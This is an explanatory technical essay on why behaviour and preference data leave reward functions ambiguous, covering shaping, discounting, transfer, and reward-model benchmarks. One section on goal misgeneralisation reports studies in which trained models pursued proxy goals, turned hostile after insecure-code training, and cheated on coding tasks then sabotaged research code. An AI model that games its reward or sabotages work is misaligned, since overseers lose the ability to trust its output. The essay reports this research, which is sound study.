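An agent that always acts optimally reveals the least about its rewards. Any choice of value for each state yields reward functions that fit its behaviour. Each optimal action gets a reward equal to the value of its state minus the discounted value of the next state, and every other action gets any reward smaller than the same formula would give it. If the observer sees only the agent's paths, and not its whole policy, rewards in the states the agent never visits are even less constrained. They only have to be low enough that the agent would not gain from a detour through those states.

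A Boltzmann-rational agent's error rate shows how much better one action is than another. This rules out changes like the one from 5 to 50, but it doesn't rule out shaping, which lowers the return of every action in a state by the same Φ(s). That term cancels in the choice formula, just as *c*(*x*) does in the Bradley-Terry model.

Rewards that depend on how a step turns out can also differ without changing behaviour, as long as their averages are the same. Suppose that when the courier rings a doorbell, the customer is at home half the time. She may get a reward of 2 when the customer is in and 0 when nobody answers. Or she may get −3 when the customer is in and 5 when nobody answers, because she prefers to leave the parcel on the step and avoid the conversation. The average is 1 in both cases. Her driving depends only on the average, so we cannot tell from it whether she likes meeting customers.

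Comparisons of whole paths would show it, since we can ask her to compare a shift on which the customer was in with one on which nobody answered. But these comparisons still leave most of the freedom to shape the reward. Shaping changes a whole path's total only by the potential of its starting state, so the comparisons stay the same if all starting states share one potential, whatever the potentials of later states. Comparing fragments of paths rules out more rewards. For example, suppose someone compares the step from A to B with doing nothing, and their errors follow the Boltzmann pattern with β = 1. They would choose the step half the time under the original reward and 99.99% of the time under the shaped one.

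| What the observer sees | What stays free in the reward | Can it rule out "loves B, dislikes G"? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | The value of each state, and the cost of each mistake | No |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with one potential for all starting states, and steps no path reaches | No |
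| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | The same, and the unit | No |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the unit, and in some environments everything but the order and the zero | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only steps that cannot happen | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each lets us distinguish some rewards that the other doesn't. Driving data and lottery choices meet this condition, because the lottery choices could show whether the courier is sociable, and the driving data could fix the unit if we know β. Neither source constrains shaping, however, so even unlimited data from both wouldn't show that the agent in the example doesn't love B. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays fixed.

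Fragments seem to solve the problem if people judge each one by the reward collected within it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* considers people who instead judge how good the decisions were. Someone who adds up rewards with β = 1 would prefer the step from B to G over the step from A to B 73% of the time, because only the step to G earns a reward. Someone who judges decisions would choose each step half the time, because both are optimal. If engineers fit a reward to the second person's answers but assume that person adds up rewards, they recover the optimal advantage function, which is an extremely shaped reward.

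### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more

We could infer from the courier's errors how much better one road was than the other, and we can infer the gap between two returns from people's errors in comparing paths. If those errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, the gap is the log-odds of choosing the better path divided by β. People who make no errors choose the better path every time, whether the gap is tiny or huge, so we can't infer its size from their choices.

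The size of the gap between returns matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one action leads for certain to a path with a return of 1, while another leads with equal probability to a path with a return of 3 or a path with a return of 0. The uncertain action is better, averaging 1.5. If the 3 is changed to 1.5, the three paths keep their order and every error-free comparison gives the same result, but the uncertain action averages only 0.75, so the certain one is better. Noisy comparisons distinguish the two cases, because at β = 1 people would choose the best path over the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

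Skalse and colleagues find that almost every source in their catalogue contains enough information to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. The notable exception is comparisons made without errors. Choices between lotteries can supply the missing information without relying on errors. We would ask people whether they prefer the certain path or an even chance of the other two, and the answer differs between the two cases. This method instead assumes that people rank lotteries by expected return.

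### The policy as its own reward

Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, measured by their entropy. Its policy has the same exponential form as a Boltzmann-rational one, except that it allows for its own future randomness when it looks ahead. Given such a policy, they find every reward that would produce it:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

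Here λ is the weight on the bonus, and *v* can be any function of the state. Each choice of *v* gives exactly one reward, and *v* is the value the agent places on each state under that reward. The terms in *v* are potential shaping with Φ = −*v*.

Counting shows that this is the right amount of freedom. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward consists of *nk* numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* undetermined, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general spaces of states and actions, where rewards can also vary freely on events with probability zero.

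If *v* is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to *r* = λ log π, the earlier reward under which the agent's goal is to act the way it acts. The courier turns right on 82% of shifts and left on 18%, so with λ = 1 this reward is −0.20 for turning right and −1.70 for turning left. The last stretch of the right-hand road offers no choice, so it has a probability of 1 and a reward of 0. Since e^−0.20 and e^−1.70 are 0.82 and 0.18, the reward reproduces her driving exactly. On this account she likes turning right and doesn't care about deliveries. The courier with rewards of 3 and 5, the one with −4 and −2.8 who finds both deliveries unpleasant, and this one all have the same reward up to potential shaping.

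The log-policy reward matters in practice because, as Cao and colleagues point out, many maximum-entropy IRL methods in effect assume that *v* is constant. Those methods treat the demonstrator as someone who never looks ahead, so when an action is attractive because of its consequences, they attribute that attraction to immediate reward.

The log-policy reward can also be used to compare policies. Shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the difference in return between two policies is the same for every reward in the class. Under the log-policy reward, always turning right beats always turning left by −0.20 − (−1.70) = 1.5, the same as 4.5 − 3 under the courier's original reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* bases statistical estimates on this fact. A researcher with records of a physician's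 treatment decisions could estimate how much the physician would lose, by the physician's own standards, under a different protocol, without identifying those standards. The estimate is in units set by the randomness of the physician's choices, and it depends on the exponential choice rule being right.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists reached the same result with models of dynamic discrete choice, which they use to infer preferences from a series of decisions, such as whether to stay in school, change jobs or retire. In these models, each option has a payoff that the economist can relate to observed circumstances, plus a random shock that only the decision-maker sees. The decision-maker always picks the best option given both.

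If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take the exponential form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the entropy-bonus model then give the same policy for the same reward, so no one can tell them apart by observing behaviour. When the courier turns left on 18% of shifts, she may be seeking variety, or she may have had a reason each time that the engineers could not see, such as an errand on that side of town. A Boltzmann-rational courier would be making mistakes, and whether preferences can be separated from mistakes is a harder problem.

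Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much choice data leaves undetermined in these models. They assume two periods and a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities of what comes next. An economist must supply three things from outside the data: the distribution of the shocks, the discount rate, and the present and future payoffs of one reference option. Given these, exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the choices. Changing any of the three assumptions gives another set that fits equally well.

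They also show that, given the shocks and the discount rate, the data determine one comparison without the reference payoffs. If the options are study and work, with work as the reference, we can learn how much better or worse it is to study this year, work next year and then choose freely than to work both years and then choose freely. We cannot learn whether studying is pleasant or only brings benefits later. If people cared only about the present, the same data would give the difference between the payoffs of study and work.

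In practice, economists often fix the payoff of one option in each state, which Kang calls the anchor action. Suppose the anchor's payoff is zero. Its probability then determines the value V of every state through

$$V(s) = -\log \pi(\text{anchor} \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \text{anchor})\, V(s')$$

which has a single solution. The log of each action's probability relative to the anchor's gives the difference in their returns, and the other payoffs follow.

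Kang's example is John Rust's study of a bus operator who must decide when to replace engines. The cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification, so replacement is a natural anchor. Kang correctly describes the assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, but the estimated payoffs are only as meaningful as the anchor. If the engineers set the courier's left turn and the last stretch of the right-hand road to zero just because the method needs numbers there, they find that turning right is worth 1.5 to her. The resulting reward is another member of the class, and nothing about the courier gives the engineers a reason to prefer it to the others.

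### Patience, and discounting that is not exponential

Suppose the engineers no longer assume that they know the discount rate or that the empty road has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9 and an empty road worth 0, the right-hand route returns 4.5. With γ = 0.5 and an empty road worth 2, it returns 2 + 0.5 × 5, which is also 4.5. A patient courier and a less patient one who enjoys the drive therefore turn right equally often. So does a courier with γ = 0 who ignores the delivery but gets 4.5 from the empty road. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a general construction that turns any reward into one with the same optimal policies at any other discount rate between 0 and 1. Magnac and Thesmar note the economic equivalent, that a model whose agents ignore the future can always match one whose agents look ahead.

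Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *kt*), describes people better than a single discount rate does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With *k* = 1, the full plan initially returns −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising returns −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

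This person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute agent keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership. The same reward therefore leads to three behaviours, and an observer who sees someone walk past the gym can't tell whether that person doesn't value fitness or doubts their own resolve.

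Ordinary potential shaping also fails under hyperbolic discounting. With exponential discounting, a reward for entering a state and a penalty 1/γ times as large for leaving it on the next step cancel whenever they occur, because the penalty always has γ times the weight of the reward. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a reward of 9 now and a penalty of 18 on the next step cancel (9 − 18/2 = 0), but evaluated one step earlier, they sum to 9/2 − 18/3 = −1.5.

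Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one reward to the other changes the return of every action by the same amount. This amount can vary between states, so there is still one free number per state. But the change in reward no longer has a simple formula. It depends on the environment and has to be worked out backwards from the end of the episode.

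The larger class can contain rewards that differ on what would be best for the person. Suppose our courier discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so the far delivery has half its full weight. Rewards of 3 and 5 for the near and far deliveries give the left-hand road an advantage of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Rewards of 0.5 and 0 give it the same advantage, so she would turn left equally often with either pair. Now suppose the engineers regard her impatience as a weakness and want a robot that serves her interests at a discount of 0.9. The robot should turn right under the first pair (4.5 against 3) and left under the second (0.5 against 0). Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment with a bounded length, for any starting reward, another reward leads to the same behaviour but a different best choice for the person, whenever the agent's weight on the next step differs from the one the engineers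 use.

The mismatch in discounting causes this problem, rather than the hyperbolic shape itself. The engineers would have the same problem with a courier who discounted exponentially at a rate of 0.5, but they could avoid it by adopting her rate. No exponential rate works for a hyperbolic discounter in every environment, because a rate of 0.5 matches the weight of 1/2 on the next step but gives 1/4 to the step after that, where the hyperbolic courier gives 1/3.

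## When do equivalent rewards stop being equivalent?

Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to opposite behaviour in another. As we saw, doorbell rewards of 2 (customer in) and 0 (no answer) fit the courier's driving as well as −3 and 5 do, because both pairs average 1 when half the customers are at home. Suppose more customers start working from home, so that 90% are in. The first pair then averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and the second averages 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 5 = −2.2. If the courier can always leave parcels in a locker for a reward of 0, she will keep ringing doorbells under the first pair and switch to the locker under the second. The engineers could not have predicted which she would do from records of her earlier driving, however long those records were.

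Economists encountered this problem in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's argument that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of the old rules can't predict how they will respond to a new policy. To predict that response, an economist needs to know the rewards people actually face, not just any rewards that reproduce their past behavior.

### The transfer theorem

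Let *h* be the courier's reward when the customer is at home and *o* her reward when the customer is out. Her old driving tells us that 0.5*h* + 0.5*o* = 1. Pick any number *L* as her average reward in the new conditions, so that 0.9*h* + 0.1*o* = *L*. These two equations always have a solution:

$$h = \frac{L - 0.2}{0.8}, \qquad o = 2 - h$$

To make the new average 100, we can take *h* = 124.75 and *o* = −122.75, and these values still fit the old driving perfectly.

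Skalse and colleagues prove that this works in general when rewards may depend on the next state. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities of the training environment and τ₂ those of the new one. For any reward R₁ and any function L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_1(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_1(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,s')] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,s')] = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_1(s,a) \ne \tau_2(s,a)$$

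The proof repeats the doorbell calculation for each state and action. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations can't conflict. R₂ therefore fits the training environment exactly, while its averages in the new environment can take any value wherever the dynamics differ.

The theorem covers all data that depend on the reward only through the returns of actions, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. It doesn't cover comparisons of individual outcomes, but even those give no information about steps that could not happen in training. Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment consists mostly of new states, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the biases of the learning algorithm.

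Skalse and Abate give an example of two rewards that are equivalent in one environment but not in another. An agent moves on a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions slip in the same way. The first reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. The second gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward still goes right, but an agent with the second goes left. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in dynamics between two environments, however small and even in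 a single state, allows rewards that are equivalent in one to disagree in the other as much as their measure of distance between rewards permits.

This is a worst case, and when the dynamics change only slightly, it requires extreme rewards. If the share of customers at home rises only from 50% to 51%, lowering the courier's average from 1 to −1 requires *h* = −99 and *o* = 101. Engineers who know that her rewards lie between −5 and 5 can be sure that the average moves by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate also discuss having the algorithm look for a simple reward, on the assumption that the true one is probably simple. That can make a good match likely if the simple rewards that fit the data are all close to each other. Both guarantees come from an assumption about the reward that engineers can't get from the driving data.

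### Changes that survive new dynamics

Potential shaping is more robust because it cancels along every path, so it doesn't matter how likely each path is. But the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end, and a new environment may add endings. In the earlier example, an agent moves from A to B to G and gets 1 for reaching G, and a potential of 10 at B changes the rewards for the two moves from 0 and 1 to 9 and −9. If the agent can now stop at B for good without penalty, it does better by stopping there under the shaped reward, but by going on to G under the original.

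Shaping also depends on the discount rate. Suppose A has a side exit with a reward of 0.7. At γ = 0.9, going to G returns 0.9 under both rewards, so the agent ignores the exit. At γ = 0.95, going to G returns 0.95 under the original reward but only 9 − 0.95 × 9 = 0.45 under the shaped one, so the agent with the shaped reward takes the exit. Skalse and Abate prove that if the data don't rule out shaped versions of a reward, they can't guarantee the right optimal policy at any other discount rate, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

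For an agent that never errs, the main cases are:

| Change to the reward | Behaviour under new transition probabilities | Behaviour under a new discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every reward | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | May differ |
| Redistributing reward among an action's outcomes | May differ | Same |
| Raising the courier's far reward from 5 to 50 | May differ | May differ |

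The rewards in the last row don't depend on chance outcomes. If floods block the far road half the time, the right turn returns 2.25 on average when the far delivery is worth 5, and 22.5 when it is worth 50. The near delivery is worth 3, so the courier turns left in the first case and right in the second.

### Simpler reward functions

Many researchers assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Ringing the doorbell then has a reward of 1 whether or not the customer is in, so there is no reward to redistribute between the two outcomes and the transfer theorem no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care how the action turns out. If the courier does care, the engineers will keep predicting an average reward of 1 after the actual average has fallen to −2.2.

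With these simpler rewards, which depend only on the state and action, shaped and original rewards no longer stay equivalent under every change in dynamics. The shaping term depends on the next state, so engineers have to build in the next state they saw in training. Moving forward at A led to B, so its shaped reward is 9. Suppose a new gate turns back anyone who moves forward at A. The original reward gives 0 for each attempt, but the shaped one still gives 9, so an agent with the shaped reward keeps walking into the gate. If the 9 were attached only to the step from A to B, the agent would get nothing, because it never reaches B. An observer can therefore use a second environment to rule out shaped rewards that the first could not.

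### Identifying a reward from several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches. They divide the ambiguity about this reward into two parts. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of the reward's zero point and unit, which doesn't affect optimal behaviour in any environment. They also count the all-zero reward as representational, because no experiment can exclude it. Experimental ambiguity is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far.

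For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* in a maze may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, but less than *x*. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent stops at *y* when *y* is four steps away and *x* is eleven, then *y* has a reward too, and the distances show roughly how the two rewards compare.

An observer who fully controls where actions lead can eliminate experimental ambiguity. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to identify the best and worst states. In every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the observer finds where each state lies on the scale, just as the lottery placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Each experiment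 halves the remaining uncertainty for all states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to place 100 states to within 1% of the range.

Few observers have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. When the observer used a single maze, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5, even in the best of many attempts. They therefore propose choosing each new maze to rule out as much of the remaining space of rewards as possible, and prove that this does nearly as well as the best achievable strategy while using only slightly more mazes.

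Two environments are often enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, for agents with an entropy bonus, whose choices also reveal the unit of reward. Cao and colleagues assume that two agents share a reward that depends on state and action, but differ in their discount rates or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward with one unknown value per state. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for every state and action. If the two environments differ enough for these equations to be independent, there are usually enough of them to solve for both sets of values, and so find the reward.

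Suppose two couriers have the same tastes, but one has a discount rate of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The first turns right on 82% of shifts and the second on 38%, so their log-odds of turning right are 1.5 and −0.5. If *e* is the reward for the empty road, then

$$0.9f + e - n = 1.5, \qquad 0.5f + e - n = -0.5$$

Subtracting gives 0.4*f* = 2, so *f* = 5. The engineers can now tell that the couriers like the far delivery, which they could not do with one courier alone. They still know only that *n* − *e* = 3. Both roads start at the depot, and the couriers never return there during a shift, so adding the same amount to both first steps changes nothing.

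The engineers could instead watch one courier before and after roadworks add another empty stretch to the right-hand road. With *f* = 5, her log-odds fall from 1.5 to 0.81 × 5 − 3 = 1.05, and the difference of 0.45 equals 0.09*f*. This comparison is much more sensitive to errors. If the measured difference is off by 0.1, the estimate of *f* is off by 1.1, compared with 0.25 for the two couriers. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, which matters because real estimates of policies always contain errors. The comparison also assumes that the extra stretch has no reward of its own. If she enjoys the view there and gets 0.2 from it, the engineers will calculate *f* = 3 instead of 5.

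Data from one environment are sometimes enough to identify an agent's rewards. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies agents with an entropy bonus and a deadline in deterministic environments. Rewards are weakly identifiable if the data determine the rewards of whole paths from the same start up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if the data determine the reward for each state and action up to a constant. Weak identifiability always holds in these environments if the starting state is fixed. Strong identifiability also requires the possible paths to vary enough to separate the rewards along them.

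The deadline helps because the agent's choices change as time runs out while its reward stays the same. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, so comparing that step with earlier ones separates immediate from future rewards, much as comparing two discount rates does. Cao and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this to work: a long enough horizon, every state within reach, and round trips from the start whose lengths share no common factor. The last condition rules out an agent that always alternates between two groups of states, since adding *c* to the rewards in one group and subtracting *c*/γ in the other would leave its behaviour unchanged.

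When actions have random outcomes, a reward may not be even weakly identifiable. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. No action makes that state more likely, so the agent chooses at random, as it would if all states had the same reward.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A trained agent can have the same ambiguity in its goal. The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every such level, so the training signal favoured neither. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.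 Placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because the two goals could earn different rewards on those levels.

The failure shows that "get the coin" is not a good description of the agent's goal, but more than one alternative fits the behavior. The goal could be "go right" or "reach the end wall", or the agent could have a set of reflexes and no goal.

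With language models, competing explanations of the same training data can range from "write flawed code" to "harm the user". In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of giving users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In a control experiment, training on the same code had almost no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

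MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found something similar with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by sabotaging research code. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated at almost every opportunity, but the misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The rate of cheating in training was therefore a poor guide to what else the model had learned. In these experiments, unlike in CoinRun, the training data were not identical, because the prompts differed between conditions. The results show that a small change in context can alter which of several explanations a model's later behaviour fits.

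### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even if we know what an agent is trying to achieve, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much we can predict from its past behaviour. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever maximises expected utility in that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the agent's model.

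In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Suppose every patient then takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at that level, so treatment 1 could work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than treatment 0's to 80 points higher, and the observer can't say which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all the training data but favour different treatments. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the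 other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

If 80% of patients in training had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%. The observer could then be certain the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that, when the new environment fixes known variables at known values, bounds of this kind are exact, meaning that any decision they don't exclude is the best one under some model that fits the data. Observing the system in several environments narrows the bounds.

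The agent's decisions are harder to predict when it knows less about what has changed. If it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. If the agent and the observer also know how common each level of blood pressure is in the new population, the observer can again set some limits. For instance, if 90% of the new population has the blood pressure level from the example, the advantage of treatment 1 is at least −0.55, though that bound may be looser than necessary.

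The agent's view of harm and fairness is even harder to infer, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60% of the training patients and treatment 0 for 40%. From the agent's point of view, the share of patients whom treatment 1 fails but treatment 0 would have helped could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. For fairness, Bellot and colleagues ask whether the agent expects the same utility for a person as it would if that person belonged to a different group. No behaviour can show that an agent fails this test or comes close to passing it.

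Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. They also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did. If the agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, the limit is −0.64. If we don't know how the agent's notion relates to the intended measure, the limit is −1, the lowest value possible, and past behaviour gives no information about which treatment the agent will choose.

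## Which measurements depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent rewards?

Researchers usually want to measure something about a reward function, such as its accuracy, the score it gives a language model, or its distance from another reward function. We can check such a measurement by replacing the reward function with another that we cannot distinguish from it using the data, then measuring again. If the result changes, it depends partly on an arbitrary choice. This tests the earlier condition, *F*(*R*₁) = *F*(*R*₂) ⇒ *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), with the measurement as *g*.

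The replacement reward has to be able to differ from the original in every way the data allow. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions adding one constant to every score, which doesn't change a ranking of answers to different prompts. But same-prompt comparisons also allow a separate constant for each prompt, which can change that ranking.

### Scores from reward models

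The birthday poems have rewards of 2 and 1, and the tax answers have rewards of 0 and −1. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to both tax rewards fits people's choices equally well. It also doesn't change the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher reward.

Average reward depends on which of the equivalent rewards we choose. The tuned model, which gives the better answer 88% of the time, averages 1.88 on poems and −0.12 on tax, so it seems to be worse at tax. Adding the 5 raises its tax average to 4.88, and it then seems to be better at tax. The gain from tuning doesn't change. The original model averaged 1.5 on poems and −0.5 on tax, so tuning added 0.38 on each prompt, with or without the 5. Developers can therefore compare two language models by average reward if both answer the same prompts, though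 the difference is still in the reward model's own unit.

Fixed cut-offs fail too. Suppose developers keep only the training answers that score above 1.5. With the original rewards, they keep only the better poem. With the shifted rewards, they also keep both tax answers, including the bad one. With DPO's implicit reward, they keep nothing. They would do better to keep answers that score well above the average for the same prompt.

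Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a tool that logs a reward model's average scores for preferred and rejected answers and the margin between them, on the hypothesis that better reward models have better margins. Both averages depend on the free constants, but the margin doesn't, because the two answers in a pair share a prompt and therefore the same constant. The margin does depend on scale, since doubling every score doubles it. A wider margin in one reward model than in another may therefore only reflect a difference in scale.

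Units matter even more when developers add reward models together. Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another scores safety. Answer A gets 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and answer B gets 1 and 1.5, so B wins by 2.5 to 2. If we double the helpfulness scores, A wins by 4 to 3.5. Comparisons alone don't determine which unit is right. If the people who judged helpfulness were careless, the gaps between the helpfulness model's scores will be small, and the model will have little weight in the sum.

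Some developers use the lowest score from several reward models, as a precaution against errors in any one of them. In that case, even adding a constant to one model's scores at a prompt can change which response wins. Suppose the first model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and the second gives them 0.5 and 1. The lowest scores are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we add 3 to the second model's scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and A wins.

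Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *RewardBench 2* when they tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. They had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Because reward models can have very different ranges, they converted the scores for each prompt into ranks before averaging, and found a slight preference of this kind. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores or changing their unit leaves the ranks within a prompt unchanged, but ranks don't show how much better one answer is than another. Developers who need that information can instead rescale each reward model's scores to have the same spread over a stated set of answers. The choice of answers then affects how the models' scores compare, so developers should publish the set they used.

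### How RewardBench 2 scores its items

RewardBench 2 is a set of 1,865 prompts for testing reward models. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Each prompt in these parts has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the good answer highest. Guessing would earn 25%. These parts pass the replacement check because any change to the rewards that keeps the order of answers to each prompt doesn't affect the result. Malik and colleagues also tested language models as judges, in some cases by asking for ratings out of ten. These ratings might be comparable across prompts, but the benchmark uses them only to find the highest-rated answer to each prompt.

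The sixth part, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring red to green. The score therefore combines accuracy with a check on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. This check compares one difference with another, so constants and units cancel, as they did for the temperature rises.

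The comparison of margins depends on the shape of the reward scale. Suppose two correct answers score 8 and 4 and the best incorrect answer scores 1. The correct answers are 4 apart, but the lower one's margin over the incorrect answer is only 3, so the model fails. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the scores become 3, 2 and 0. The order is the same, but the correct answers are now 1 apart and the margin is 2, so the model passes. A Ties result is therefore meaningful only if we accept the Bradley-Terry curve or some other rule for turning choices into amounts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because its judges pick the best of four answers, and Ties doesn't fit that format. The remaining 1,763 cases test order alone.

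A scoring choice that looks like a harmless convention can change how answers are ranked. The leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face list a "ref-free" way to score models trained with DPO, which leaves out the original model's probabilities, π_ref. Dropping λ log *Z*(*x*) was safe because it is the same for every answer to a prompt, but π_ref differs between answers. In the earlier variant where the original model wrote the better poem only 10% of the time, the tuned model writes it 45% of the time and the worse poem 55%. DPO's implicit reward correctly ranks the better poem higher, but the ref-free score reverses the order.

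### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal usefulness

A measurement can also be too stable, staying the same when something relevant to our purpose changes. Accuracy, for example, depends only on how the reward orders responses. That order is enough for best-of-*N* sampling, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much the rewards differ.

Malik and colleagues' results fit this distinction. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They also used 17 of the reward models to train a language model by PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests before training. Training with any of nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, with no clear relation to benchmark score. A reward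 model that scored 73 on the benchmark, but was built on a different base model, raised it to only 54.5. An earlier study of the first RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between benchmark score and success in training among the top reward models.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one explanation. For a prompt *x* and a language model with policy π, they define reward variance as

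$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

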